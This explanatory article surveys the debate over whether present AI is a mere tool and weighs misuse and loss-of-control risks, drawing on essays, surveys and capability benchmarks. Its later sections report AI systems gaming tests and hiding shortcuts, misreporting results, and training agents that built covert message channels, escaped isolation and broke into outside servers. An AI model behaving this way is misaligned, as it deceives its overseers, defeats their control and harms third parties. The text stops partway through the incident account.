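# Present-day AI as an automation tool, and the debate over misinformation and misuse risks

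## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text and code or generate images came into wide use after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Researchers disagree about which of the dangers of these systems deserve most concern. Some think that public fear of AI-made falsehoods and AI-assisted crime often exceeds the measured harm, because present systems are software for automating mental work. Some of these researchers worry far more about later systems that people might be unable to stop, while others call that prospect speculative. Critics of both groups answer that AI is already doing serious damage.

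### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that calculates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a text. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every piece in its vocabulary, with "Paris" near the top. The program picks one piece, adds it to the text and calculates again, building up an answer piece by piece. The calculation uses a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set through training instead of writing rules by hand. The weights produce gibberish at first. Developers run the model over an enormous collection of text, compare its predictions with the words that actually follow, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights slightly after each error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this "pre-training" takes weeks or months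 on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The result is a base model, which continues text. When asked a question, it may continue with more questions, because the internet has many lists of them. To make the model answer, developers train it further on examples of good replies, then reward the outputs that human raters prefer and penalise the ones they dislike. For mathematics and code, they can reward answers that a computer has checked. A chatbot is a product built around a model trained this way. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and connections to other software. Some systems also have filters that block harmful requests or replies.

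An agent needs software tools and repetition as well. Suppose someone asks for the cheapest train to Lyon on Friday. A surrounding program, which engineers call scaffolding, passes the request to the model with a list of available actions. The model outputs a request for a web search. The scaffolding runs the search, adds the results to the text and runs the model again. The next output may open a timetable, and a later one may fill in a booking form. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a signal that the task is finished. Each pass is the same kind of calculation as in a chatbot, but the scaffolding carries out actions based on the output, often with nobody checking between steps.

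In arguments about risk, a "tool" is a system that does a task a person has set, within limits that people choose and can change. Engineers also use the word for the browsers and calculators that an agent operates. Whether AI is a tool in the first sense depends partly on how it is deployed, because the same model can run in a chat window, where a person reads every reply, or in an agent that spends money.

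### Four words for what can go wrong

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it. A person spreads misinformation if they ask a chatbot whether a medicine is safe with alcohol, get a wrong answer and forward it to their family, even if they are trying to help. If the sender knows the answer is false and wants to deceive, it is disinformation.

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write an email that seems to come from the recipient's bank. The request may look innocent, because a swindler and a marketing department can make the same request for a persuasive email. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make this point in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

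Misalignment occurs when an AI system acts against what its developer or user intended, even if no one meant any harm. This often happens because the instruction left out something that everyone took for granted. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the term more broadly to include conflict with the values or norms of society as a whole. The narrower sense is more useful here because it distinguishes a system that acts against people's intentions from one that does what a malicious user wants.

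Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that matter. There are no everyday cases, but one can imagine a shop that hands its ordering and payments to an AI agent, notices money going to the wrong suppliers and cancels the agent's password, then finds that copies of the agent on rented computers are still making payments. The shop could still ask its bank for help. Researchers worry about larger scenarios in which, by the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is "no clear path to regaining control".

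The paperclip robot is misaligned, but its owner can switch it off. Much of the argument about future systems is over whether their owners could still do so.

### Four premises and a conclusion

Different people hold different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Present AI systems are mainly automation tools.
2. The right measure of a tool's harm is what it adds to the means people already have.
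3. For misinformation and much misuse, that addition has so far been small.
4. Loss of control over future systems could be far worse, and present harms do not measure it.

Conclusion: concern about existing systems is sometimes out of proportion.

Premise 1 describes present AI systems, and anyone can check it against what they do and how people use them. Strictly, automation means a machine does a task in a person's place, while augmentation means it helps the person do it. Under Premise 1, present systems may do either, but they do not mostly pursue ends of their own.

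Premise 2 is a rule for counting harm. If a spammer could already reach a million inboxes, only the additional victims that result from using a chatbot count as harm from the chatbot. Researchers call this additional harm marginal risk. No experiment could prove the rule correct, though people can argue about whether it is fair or complete.

Premise 3 is an empirical finding that applies to a particular time. A better model or a year of worse misuse could overturn it, and the phrase "much misuse" already allows for exceptions.

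Premise 4 is a forecast. If, as its second half states, present harms do not measure the danger of losing control, then that danger cannot be judged from either a year with few chatbot harms or a wave of deepfake fraud (fraud with realistic synthetic audio or video of real people). The expert assessments are consistent with this. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) recorded broad agreement that the systems then known posed no significant risk of loss of control. Experts disagreed about future systems: some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 report, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, still judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but found them improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.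 A later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), found "weak plausibility" for such scenarios and treated that as grounds for continued monitoring.

The argument is incomplete as it stands. "Out of proportion" compares harm with concern, but none of the four premises is about how concerned people are. The argument also needs evidence that the fear, the press coverage or the spending exceeds the added harm. Premise 4 supports a further claim, that some of the concern should move to future systems, and does not fill this gap. The word "sometimes" makes the conclusion modest, since one inflated fear would make it true even if others were well founded.

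Accepting one premise does not commit anyone to the next. A person can agree that a chatbot is a tool and still hold its maker answerable for everything people do with it, which rejects premise 2. Another can adopt the marginal measure and find that AI adds substantially to a particular crime. Someone who thinks the added harm has been small so far may expect no takeover, and someone who fears a takeover may also think the present harm is serious.

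### Three views

The normal technology view takes its name from Narayanan and Kapoor. Their sense of "normal" includes electricity, since a normal technology can transform society while spreading over decades under the control of people and institutions. They accept premises 1 and 2 and broadly grant premise 3, though they count a polluted information ecosystem among the large social risks. They doubt premise 4. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero and that research could help settle the question. Their tone has since become more urgent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that how fast AI has effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change.

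The control-risk view starts from premise 4. Its holders often grant the first three premises for earlier systems but take little comfort from them because of a forecast about later ones. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will make present estimates of what AI cannot do worthless. In a later joint piece, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two teams explain where they differ. The *AI 2027* team expects continuous progress that speeds up sharply once AI automates AI research, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year economic gains.

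People who hold the present-harms view dispute premise 3 and the conclusion. They think the damage AI does now should come first and that talk of takeover distracts from it. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complained that safety fears had "completely hijacked" public and policy debate that September, and that the language of superintelligence misdirects public concern. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also criticized the older term "AI", arguing that it lumps together chess programs, face matching and text generators in a way that helps to sell them. These critics may hold premise 1 more firmly than anyone. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, for example, have called language models "synthetic text-extruding machines".

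In *VET*, a scheme for sorting public claims about AI, Morris (2026) puts Bender and Hanna under "AI Denial" and sees an apparent conflict in saying both that AI works badly and that it does great harm. Both can be true, because an employer or a welfare office may adopt a system that works badly, and its failures can then hurt people. The charge that stories of doom distract from other AI risks is weaker, at least as it applies to the public. Morris cites evidence that such stories raise fear of extinction without lowering concern about those other risks. They may still divert politicians' time and research money.

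### Whether the divisions are real

People in these camps could just be using different words for similar expectations. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first posted in December 2025 and since revised, looks for the exact points where opposing arguments contradict each other. The study used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, along with the premises under each, from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series, from April 2018 to March 2026. The models labelled every premise as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones on the same topic, including arguments by people who had never debated each other, and identified the "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the rest were settled.

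On existential risk, the danger that AI ends or permanently cripples humanity, 82% of the 9,182 pairs reached conclusions that one person could not hold together, so the disagreement is mostly real. The figure was 37% for AI and jobs, and 26% for AI and human relationships. Of the root disagreements about existential risk, 40% were over causal claims, 26% over forecasts, 19% over present facts and 11% over values. Present facts caused relatively few of these disagreements even though they made up 39% of the premises.

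The disagreement between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy illustrates the reasoning behind the percentages. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects capability to arrive gradually and thinks that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about premise 4, that is, how fast capability will come and whether humanity would get a second chance after a failure.

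The study is less useful on premise 3 because misinformation was not among the three topics it compared in detail. Its speakers were all guests on a single podcast that leans scientific and technical. Language models also did the sorting. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but their check did not cover the later step of matching disagreements. The study also found, incidentally, that 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, which is relevant to the gap in the four-premise argument.

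Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found a similar split between two clusters of belief, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Of the respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, a much stronger claim than premise 1, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The clusters are loose, however. Catastrophic risks were overstated in the view of 43%, but 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. Only about one in ten of the people Field approached replied, and most of the safety researchers who did came through one Cambridge fellowship, so the percentages are a poor guide to the views of the whole profession.

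Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will resolve these differences, which they attribute to worldviews and habits of reasoning. Koçak and colleagues are more hopeful about onlookers than about the disputants, because people can revise forecasts as events unfold, provided that belonging to a camp has not already become part of their identity. Premise 3 is easier to test because its evidence comes from elections, frauds and break-ins that have already happened.

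## What it means to call an AI system a tool

Premise 1 describes present AI systems as mainly automation tools. Someone who calls an AI system "only a tool" may mean any of four things:

- People set its goals.
- People can stop it.
- It has no aims of its own.
- Its effects resemble those of earlier technology.

The earlier definition of a tool combines the claims about setting goals and stopping. It leaves open whether the system has aims and how large its effects will be.

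Calling an AI system a tool can mean that people set its goals, that it has no aims of its own, that people can stop it, or that its effects will be like those of earlier technologies. Speakers often slide from one of these claims to another, but one can be true when another is false. A computer worm has no aims and does what its programmer decided, but the programmer may be unable to stop it once it has spread. An employee works towards goals that a manager sets but has private aims as well. A dog on a lead also has aims, but its owner can stop it. A market has no aims and nobody sets goals for it, yet it moves prices. People built the atomic bomb, chose its targets and could have left it in storage, yet it changed war as no earlier weapon had. An AI system with aims of its own might still spread through the economy as slowly as electric power did, if firms took decades to trust it.

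### Tools and agents, 2012 to 2019

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, had to decide whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, a small charity that worked on the dangers of future AI. The Institute expected an AI far more intelligent than people to have a "utility function", a rule that scores possible states of the world, and to reshape the world to raise its score. The Institute wanted to work out beforehand how to make that function harmless. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that such an AI need not pursue anything at all.

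Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. The tool then displays A, with its likely results and some alternatives, while the agent carries A out. Because the tool is not instructed to make P large in the world, Karnofsky thought it was a category error to describe it as wanting something, and he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. It could still misinterpret a question and rank a bad answer first.

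He expected advanced AI to work this way by default, because nearly all existing software could work this way. Some people told him that teams racing for power would build agents anyway. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do so was unlikely to apply the Institute's safety theory, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That argument has some force against funding the Institute, but it does little to ease concerns about the race.

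Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, where he renamed the proposal "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". A short post called *Tools want to become agents* explains why the planning matters. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best way to reach a goal with the money, energy and influence they have. The AI is also one of their resources, and may be the most capable one, so the best plan may be to let it act. A program with no aims could recommend this, and an owner in a hurry could accept.

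In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that competition would push owners to let their systems act without approval, because having a person approve every action is slow. If approval takes a share h of the time each decision needs, improving the machine can make the whole process at most 1/h times faster. If a trade needs one second of calculation and one second of approval, h is one half, so a faster machine can at most double the firm's speed. Even if engineers make the calculation a thousand times faster, the trade still takes just over a second. A rival with the same machine and no approval step trades about a thousand times faster. Customers add to the pressure because they mostly want the result, such as reaching a destination, rather than directions for getting there.

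Gwern also doubted that the human check would stay useful. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, people improved on the program's choices, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as a misplaced click.

Gwern also argued that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to study and try out situations that nobody has recorded. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, reached professional strength by learning to predict moves in human games, and became superhuman by playing against itself. Language models fit this argument less well, since much of their knowledge comes from predicting fixed text, before any training by reward. But they also make the distinction between tools and agents less clear. Gwern noted that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could imitate agents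 well after training on prediction alone. Whether such a program behaves as a tool in Karnofsky's sense can depend on what a user types.

The economic forecast has held up well. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects announcements from that year in which OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI promoted agents. These products still have Karnofsky's two steps, however. The model outputs a proposed action as text and the scaffolding carries it out, so an engineer can still make the system display the action instead of executing it. But they lack the readable list of options and scores that he was counting on.

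In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a model he called comprehensive AI services. In this model, many systems each do a bounded job, and together they can do whatever a general intelligence could, including developing new services. Drexler accepted that people would build agents as one product among many, but he doubted that progress depended on them.

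Drexler's main example was translation, a task that ends once the translated text is produced. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of chemistry and history, but training for quality and efficiency would direct all of it to the text at hand. Drexler drew on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Writers on AI danger usually cite it to warn that a highly intelligent system may pursue terrible ends. Drexler pointed out that a highly intelligent system can equally well have a small goal that lasts only a minute, and such a goal gives it no use for money, power or its own survival.

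Drexler thought AI services could strengthen bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build, and he wanted more research on how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging among them. He expected broad ability to come from combining narrow systems, but a single language model can now translate, write code and plan journeys. People can still give such a model a bounded job, but the bounds then come from its instructions and permissions, which are easier to loosen than limits on its ability would be.

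### Print, markets and electricity

More recent versions of the tool view start from history. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) groups large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, defined a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, as writing and sound recording did. A social technology condenses scattered knowledge into something people can act on. A price, for instance, sums up many facts about supply and demand that buyers don't need to know. Large models do both with text and images. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter draws on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants and on the ratings workers gave the model's outputs.

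On this account, a large model has no aims, and making it bigger will not give it any. Farrell and colleagues allowed that some future system might resemble an intelligent agent, but treated that as a separate subject. Farrell and Shalizi kept to this position in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calling it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The account is most convincing for a model that completes or rewrites text. The history of print explains where an agent's knowledge came from, but is less useful for predicting what the agent will do when it has access to accounts and money.

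Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which Farrell and colleagues expressly distinguish from cultural technologies. The claim that AI's effects resemble those of earlier technology therefore means different things depending on which technology AI is compared with. Print spread ideas and unsettled governments, while electric power mostly changed how people produced things.

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor present "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that current AI is a tool and that it is inaccurate to think of it as a humanlike mind. The prediction is that AI will remain a tool, controlled by people and organisations, for the foreseeable future. The prescription is that people should treat AI as a tool and use ordinary institutions to keep it one. Anyone who doubts the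 prediction, as holders of the control-risk view do, can reject it without rejecting the other two claims. They have more reason to work at keeping AI a tool, since control takes more effort if people might lose it.

The prediction depends on a sequence of four steps. Invention produces a new method, such as the language model, and innovation turns it into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use one, and diffusion is the wider spread of use through society, which may require new laws and differently organised firms. A sudden advance in invention can therefore take decades to affect the economy. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity brought little measurable gain in productivity. Factory owners benefited much only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.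 Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey is more than two years old, so it is better evidence of the gap between trying a product and relying on it than of present use.

Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that people can control AI, even though they accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They dispute that capability must bring power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. Theorists of superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will gain power, so they focus on giving it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on preventing it from gaining power. Their view therefore rests more on the claim that people can stop AI than on the claim that it has no aims.

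In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues restated the position when they announced a research organisation called STABL. None of their four theses uses the word "tool". One repeats their point about the pace of human and organisational change. The others are that advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology, that institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and that society needs a broad set of defences. Alignment is one of these defences, and the most neglected is resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover.

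Kapoor and colleagues also drew a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and a social effect. People in one corner expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues place many heads of AI companies there, along with some of the industry's strongest critics. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. STABL belongs in the corner for people who take both seriously.

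In medicine, for example, this changes the emphasis. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. The 2025 essay used such delays mainly as evidence that change would be gradual. Kapoor and colleagues now also ask how to shorten them, for example by testing drugs in computer simulations. Shorter delays would bring benefits sooner but leave less time to adjust than the essay predicted. Kapoor and colleagues also now focus more on AI that automates AI research. The essay predicted that such automation would increase gradually, with no single moment of take-off. The new organisation plans to test for it repeatedly to get early warning.

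### Four systems compared

Which of the four claims are true depends on whether the system is a pocket calculator, an automatic trading program, a chatbot that drafts a letter, or an agent that works on code for a day.

| System | Do people set its goals? | Can people stop it? | Is it free of aims of its own? | Do its effects resemble those of earlier technology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, those of slide rules and printed tables |
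| Trading program | Yes | Yes, but perhaps too late | Yes | Partly: trading is old, the speed is new |
| Chatbot drafting a letter | Yes, the user and the developer between them | Yes, by discarding the draft | Probably | Yes, but the earlier technology may be print |
| Coding agent | The task, but not every target it works towards | Usually, though its changes may remain | Disputed | Too early to know |

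The trading program is an agent by Karnofsky's definition because it buys and sells without human approval, though its only goal is the one its firm gave it. The difficulty is stopping it in time. Gwern cites the trading firm Knight Capital, whose losses mounted while staff tried to find out what had gone wrong, and argues that a high-speed firm could not stay profitable with many people in the loop. But people can react slowly without necessarily losing control. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, new curbs on trading included circuit breakers, which halt the market automatically when prices move too far. People's ability to stop a program may depend more on safeguards like these than on the program itself.

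The letter complicates the question of who "people" are, because the applicant chooses the job and the facts, but the developer's training has already shaped the tone. One such letter matters little, but if a million applicants use the same few models, employers may receive a million similar letters. Farrell and colleagues think large models might produce this kind of cultural sameness.

The word "tool" fits the coding agent least well. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed software tests by returning the exact values they expected, without solving the general problem, and sometimes altered the tests. *Aren't AIs just tools?* quotes users who found that it had put these shortcuts in separate files, out of sight. No user had asked for this. Whether one calls passing the tests the model's own aim or calls the behaviour a flaw in how training scored its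 work, a person who sets a task may come back to code that meets a different target. Closing the session stops the agent but does not undo changes already sent to a live website. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving a system only the access its task requires and making its actions reversible, which would help with both problems.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote

A programmer wrote the rules a calculator uses to add, but a language model's way of answering questions came from training, which adjusted its weights until the outputs scored well. Yudkowsky and Soares summarise this in their supplement by calling AIs "grown, not crafted". They conclude that engineers cannot get a docile tool just by wanting one, and add that training for effectiveness tends to make systems more driven. The claim about drive needs separate evidence, since a translation model is also grown but does not seem driven.

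The best reply is that people can control something without having designed its internal workings. Brewers managed yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was. Drexler argued that developers can limit the information and resources a system receives, the channels it can use and its ability to change itself, even if its internal workings remain opaque. Narayanan and Kapoor add auditing, live monitoring and fail-safes, which return a system to a safe state when it malfunctions. They regard human approval of every action as an extreme form of control that usually turns into rubber-stamping or loses out to less careful competitors. They agree with Gwern on that point but do not conclude that agents must escape control.

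These methods still depend on people noticing what a system has learned. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. No engineer intended that, and nobody would call the product an agent. The objection therefore seriously weakens the idea that setting a system's goal determines what it will do. It is less effective against the claim that people can stop the system, because a hospital can switch off a bad predictor. The debate over loss of control concerns whether people could also stop a far more capable system.

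### "Just software"

Another objection is that calling AI "just software" reveals little about its consequences. Route-finding apps are Karnofsky's own example of a tool, and Gwern points out that they change the traffic they measure. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town each morning by two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow bridge that takes one minute for every hundred cars using it. The drivers split evenly, so each journey takes 65 minutes, 20 of them on the bridge. An app then shows everyone a short cut between the routes that takes almost no time and lets a driver use both bridges and neither wide road. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a bridge takes 40 minutes, which is still faster than a wide road, so every driver switches. Each journey now takes 80 minutes. Mathematicians call this Braess's paradox. The app had no aims and gave each driver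 correct advice, but it made everyone's journey 15 minutes longer.

Larger cases can involve something as simple as a list of economic indicators, which needs no computer and is not an intelligent agent. Farrell and colleagues describe how central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where instability built up until the crisis of 2008.

Defenders of the phrase can reply that it keeps people from inferring a system's motives from its power. A system may do great harm without plotting anything, and people who look for a plot may miss the harm. The phrase also keeps attention on the companies that build and deploy the system, which Narayanan and Kapoor hold primarily responsible for preventing accidents. They do not use the phrase to minimise AI's effects. They argue that if AI is normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and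 the decline of the free press become more important than catastrophic misalignment, because these harms come from people using AI for their own ends. Farrell and colleagues likewise think that classing large models with print and markets implies a greater potential impact.

The reply is less convincing when nobody can trace the harm. After a car crash, investigators can often identify a faulty part and its maker. Nobody mistakes the software behind social media feeds for a mind either, but researchers still disagree about how much damage the feeds do. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media as a case where market pressure arguably failed to protect the public and regulators were slow to act.

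## How far current systems behave like tools

Records of what people ask AI systems to do are the simplest evidence on premise 1, that present systems are mainly automation tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes one such record, the Anthropic Economic Index.

### What people hand over

To compile the Index, an automated system labels how the person and the model divided the work in a sample of conversations with Claude, while keeping the contents private. Anthropic (2026) takes the conversations partly from Claude.ai, its consumer chat service, and partly from its API (application programming interface), which other firms' software uses to send requests to Claude. For its report on February 2026, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations from 5 to 12 February, and The Decoder gives the sample size as one million.

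In its January 2026 report, Anthropic classes a conversation as automation if the user hands the task to Claude, and as augmentation if the user learns something, works through versions of a task with Claude or gets feedback from it. In November 2025, it classed 52% of Claude.ai conversations as augmentation and 45% as automation. Automation had been ahead in an earlier report. By February 2026, augmentation had reached 53%, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Automation is more common when businesses use Claude through the API, and in September 2025 Anthropic found it in 77% of those uses.

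The API figure later fell sharply, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified. The Decoder also reports that coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes up a growing share. The percentages can therefore change when customers switch products, even if nobody gives the model more freedom.

The split between automation and augmentation does not measure autonomy. Someone who pastes in a paragraph and asks for it in Spanish has automated a translation, though the model had almost nothing to decide. Steering a coding agent for an afternoon may count as augmentation, even if the agent takes hundreds of steps between corrections. Premise 1 allows for both cases. The Index supports the premise to the extent that it shows people and firms using Claude for a very wide range of ordinary work, but it provides little information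 about what an agent does between the request and the result.

In some API use, people take little part in individual exchanges. PPC Land's example is trading software that has Claude monitor market positions, propose investments and keep traders informed. The Index would probably count this as automation whether a trader decides on each proposal or the firm sends the proposals straight to its ordering system.

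### How much work agents finish alone

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) also tests the premise, by giving AI agents whole jobs to finish on their own. It uses 240 freelance projects from 23 fields that people had already completed for pay. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's. The index is the percentage of projects that pass. The best agent in the original study scored 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Much of the failed work was below professional standard, and some was incomplete.

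*Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's November 2026 launch page for its newest general model, reports a score of 41.3% at the "high effort" setting, which allows more computation on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both slightly older, scored about 21%. Over 13 months, the best result rose from one project in 40 to about two in five.

The case for calling AI a tool because it needs a person's help at every step is now much weaker. But the index tests whether an agent can do jobs that people chose. A client wrote each brief and supplied the files, and the agent never had to find a customer or decide whether a project was worth doing. The client also has to check the results. At a score of 41.3%, someone who hands over ten projects can expect about four good results, but has to inspect all ten to find them.

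Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, ran a similar test on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, that require a model to gather background information and use software. Graders score the result against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

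In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch treats that as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back all of the work if an employee had submitted it. Some mistakes were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

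In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the staff standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

The same model can satisfy clients on two freelance projects in five and still fall short of Epoch's standard, partly because the tasks differ. A freelance brief has to make sense to a stranger, whereas Epoch's staff work from examples and shared habits. Epoch also removes tasks from its test once AI can do them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. AI will therefore keep failing some of the tasks that remain, even as Epoch hands over more of its work.

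In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied the use of AI tools by more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who took up a tool with similar developers and compared how their numbers of "commits", the individual changes that a programmer saves to a project, changed. Autocomplete, which suggests the next piece of code as someone types, raised commits by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with agents that work in conversation with the programmer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

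Much less of the increase reached users. The developers produced 50% more projects and 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan's summary. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps in four large marketplaces rose moderately, but total app use did not rise.

Their explanation is that people are the bottleneck. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at a low 0.25. A standard economic formula shows what such a number implies. If A is AI effort, H is human effort and both matter equally at the start, output is

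Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

When A and H are both 1, output is 1. If A rises by 180% to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises only to 1.24, and even unlimited AI effort cannot raise it above 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption for this example, but with any weights, a low elasticity means that extra code soon adds almost nothing unless people can deal with it.

The study is good evidence that people still control much of the path from code to finished product, as we would expect if premise 1 is true, but weaker evidence that they will keep that control. A firm that writes nearly three times as much code but releases only 30% more software has an obvious reason to cut back on human checking, which is the pressure Gwern described. Commits also don't show whose idea a change was, so the 180% increase measures activity, not how independently the agents worked.

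### Gaming the test

Ordinary software usually fails by crashing or by carrying out a bad instruction exactly. AI agents can also fail by finding a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this when it altered software tests. If a shortcut passes the automatic check used in training, training reinforces it just as it would a real solution.

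OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent from about a decade ago that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. A more recent agent, assigned to recreate a piece of software, used an unknown weakness in the test system to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. Before it acted, its written output included the question of whether this was allowed. Current models generate such working notes, called a chain of thought, on the way to an answer or action, and researchers read them for clues to why a model did something. The notes may be incomplete, but they are often the best evidence available.

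OpenAI found that this kind of complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to one of its internal research models, and that training then reinforced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when the tools they needed were missing or broken. In a more mundane case, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported in May 2026 that a different internal model had bypassed its restrictions and posted test results on GitHub, despite instructions to post them in an internal chat channel.

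### The incidents of summer 2026

Between late July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that AI agents had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In such tests, developers tell an agent to break into a practice target to measure how dangerous the model might be. The agents had been told to attack, but they attacked people and companies nobody had told them to target.

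The most serious case began at OpenAI in May. OpenAI had meant to keep agents in training apart and offline, but they found ways to leave one another messages in a shared internal system and to reach the internet. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not learn how significant the messages were. They rebuilt the system, incidentally erasing the messages, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online.

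Many of the agents were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up in the messages. The agents began searching for answers elsewhere and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of a group of research computers inside OpenAI.

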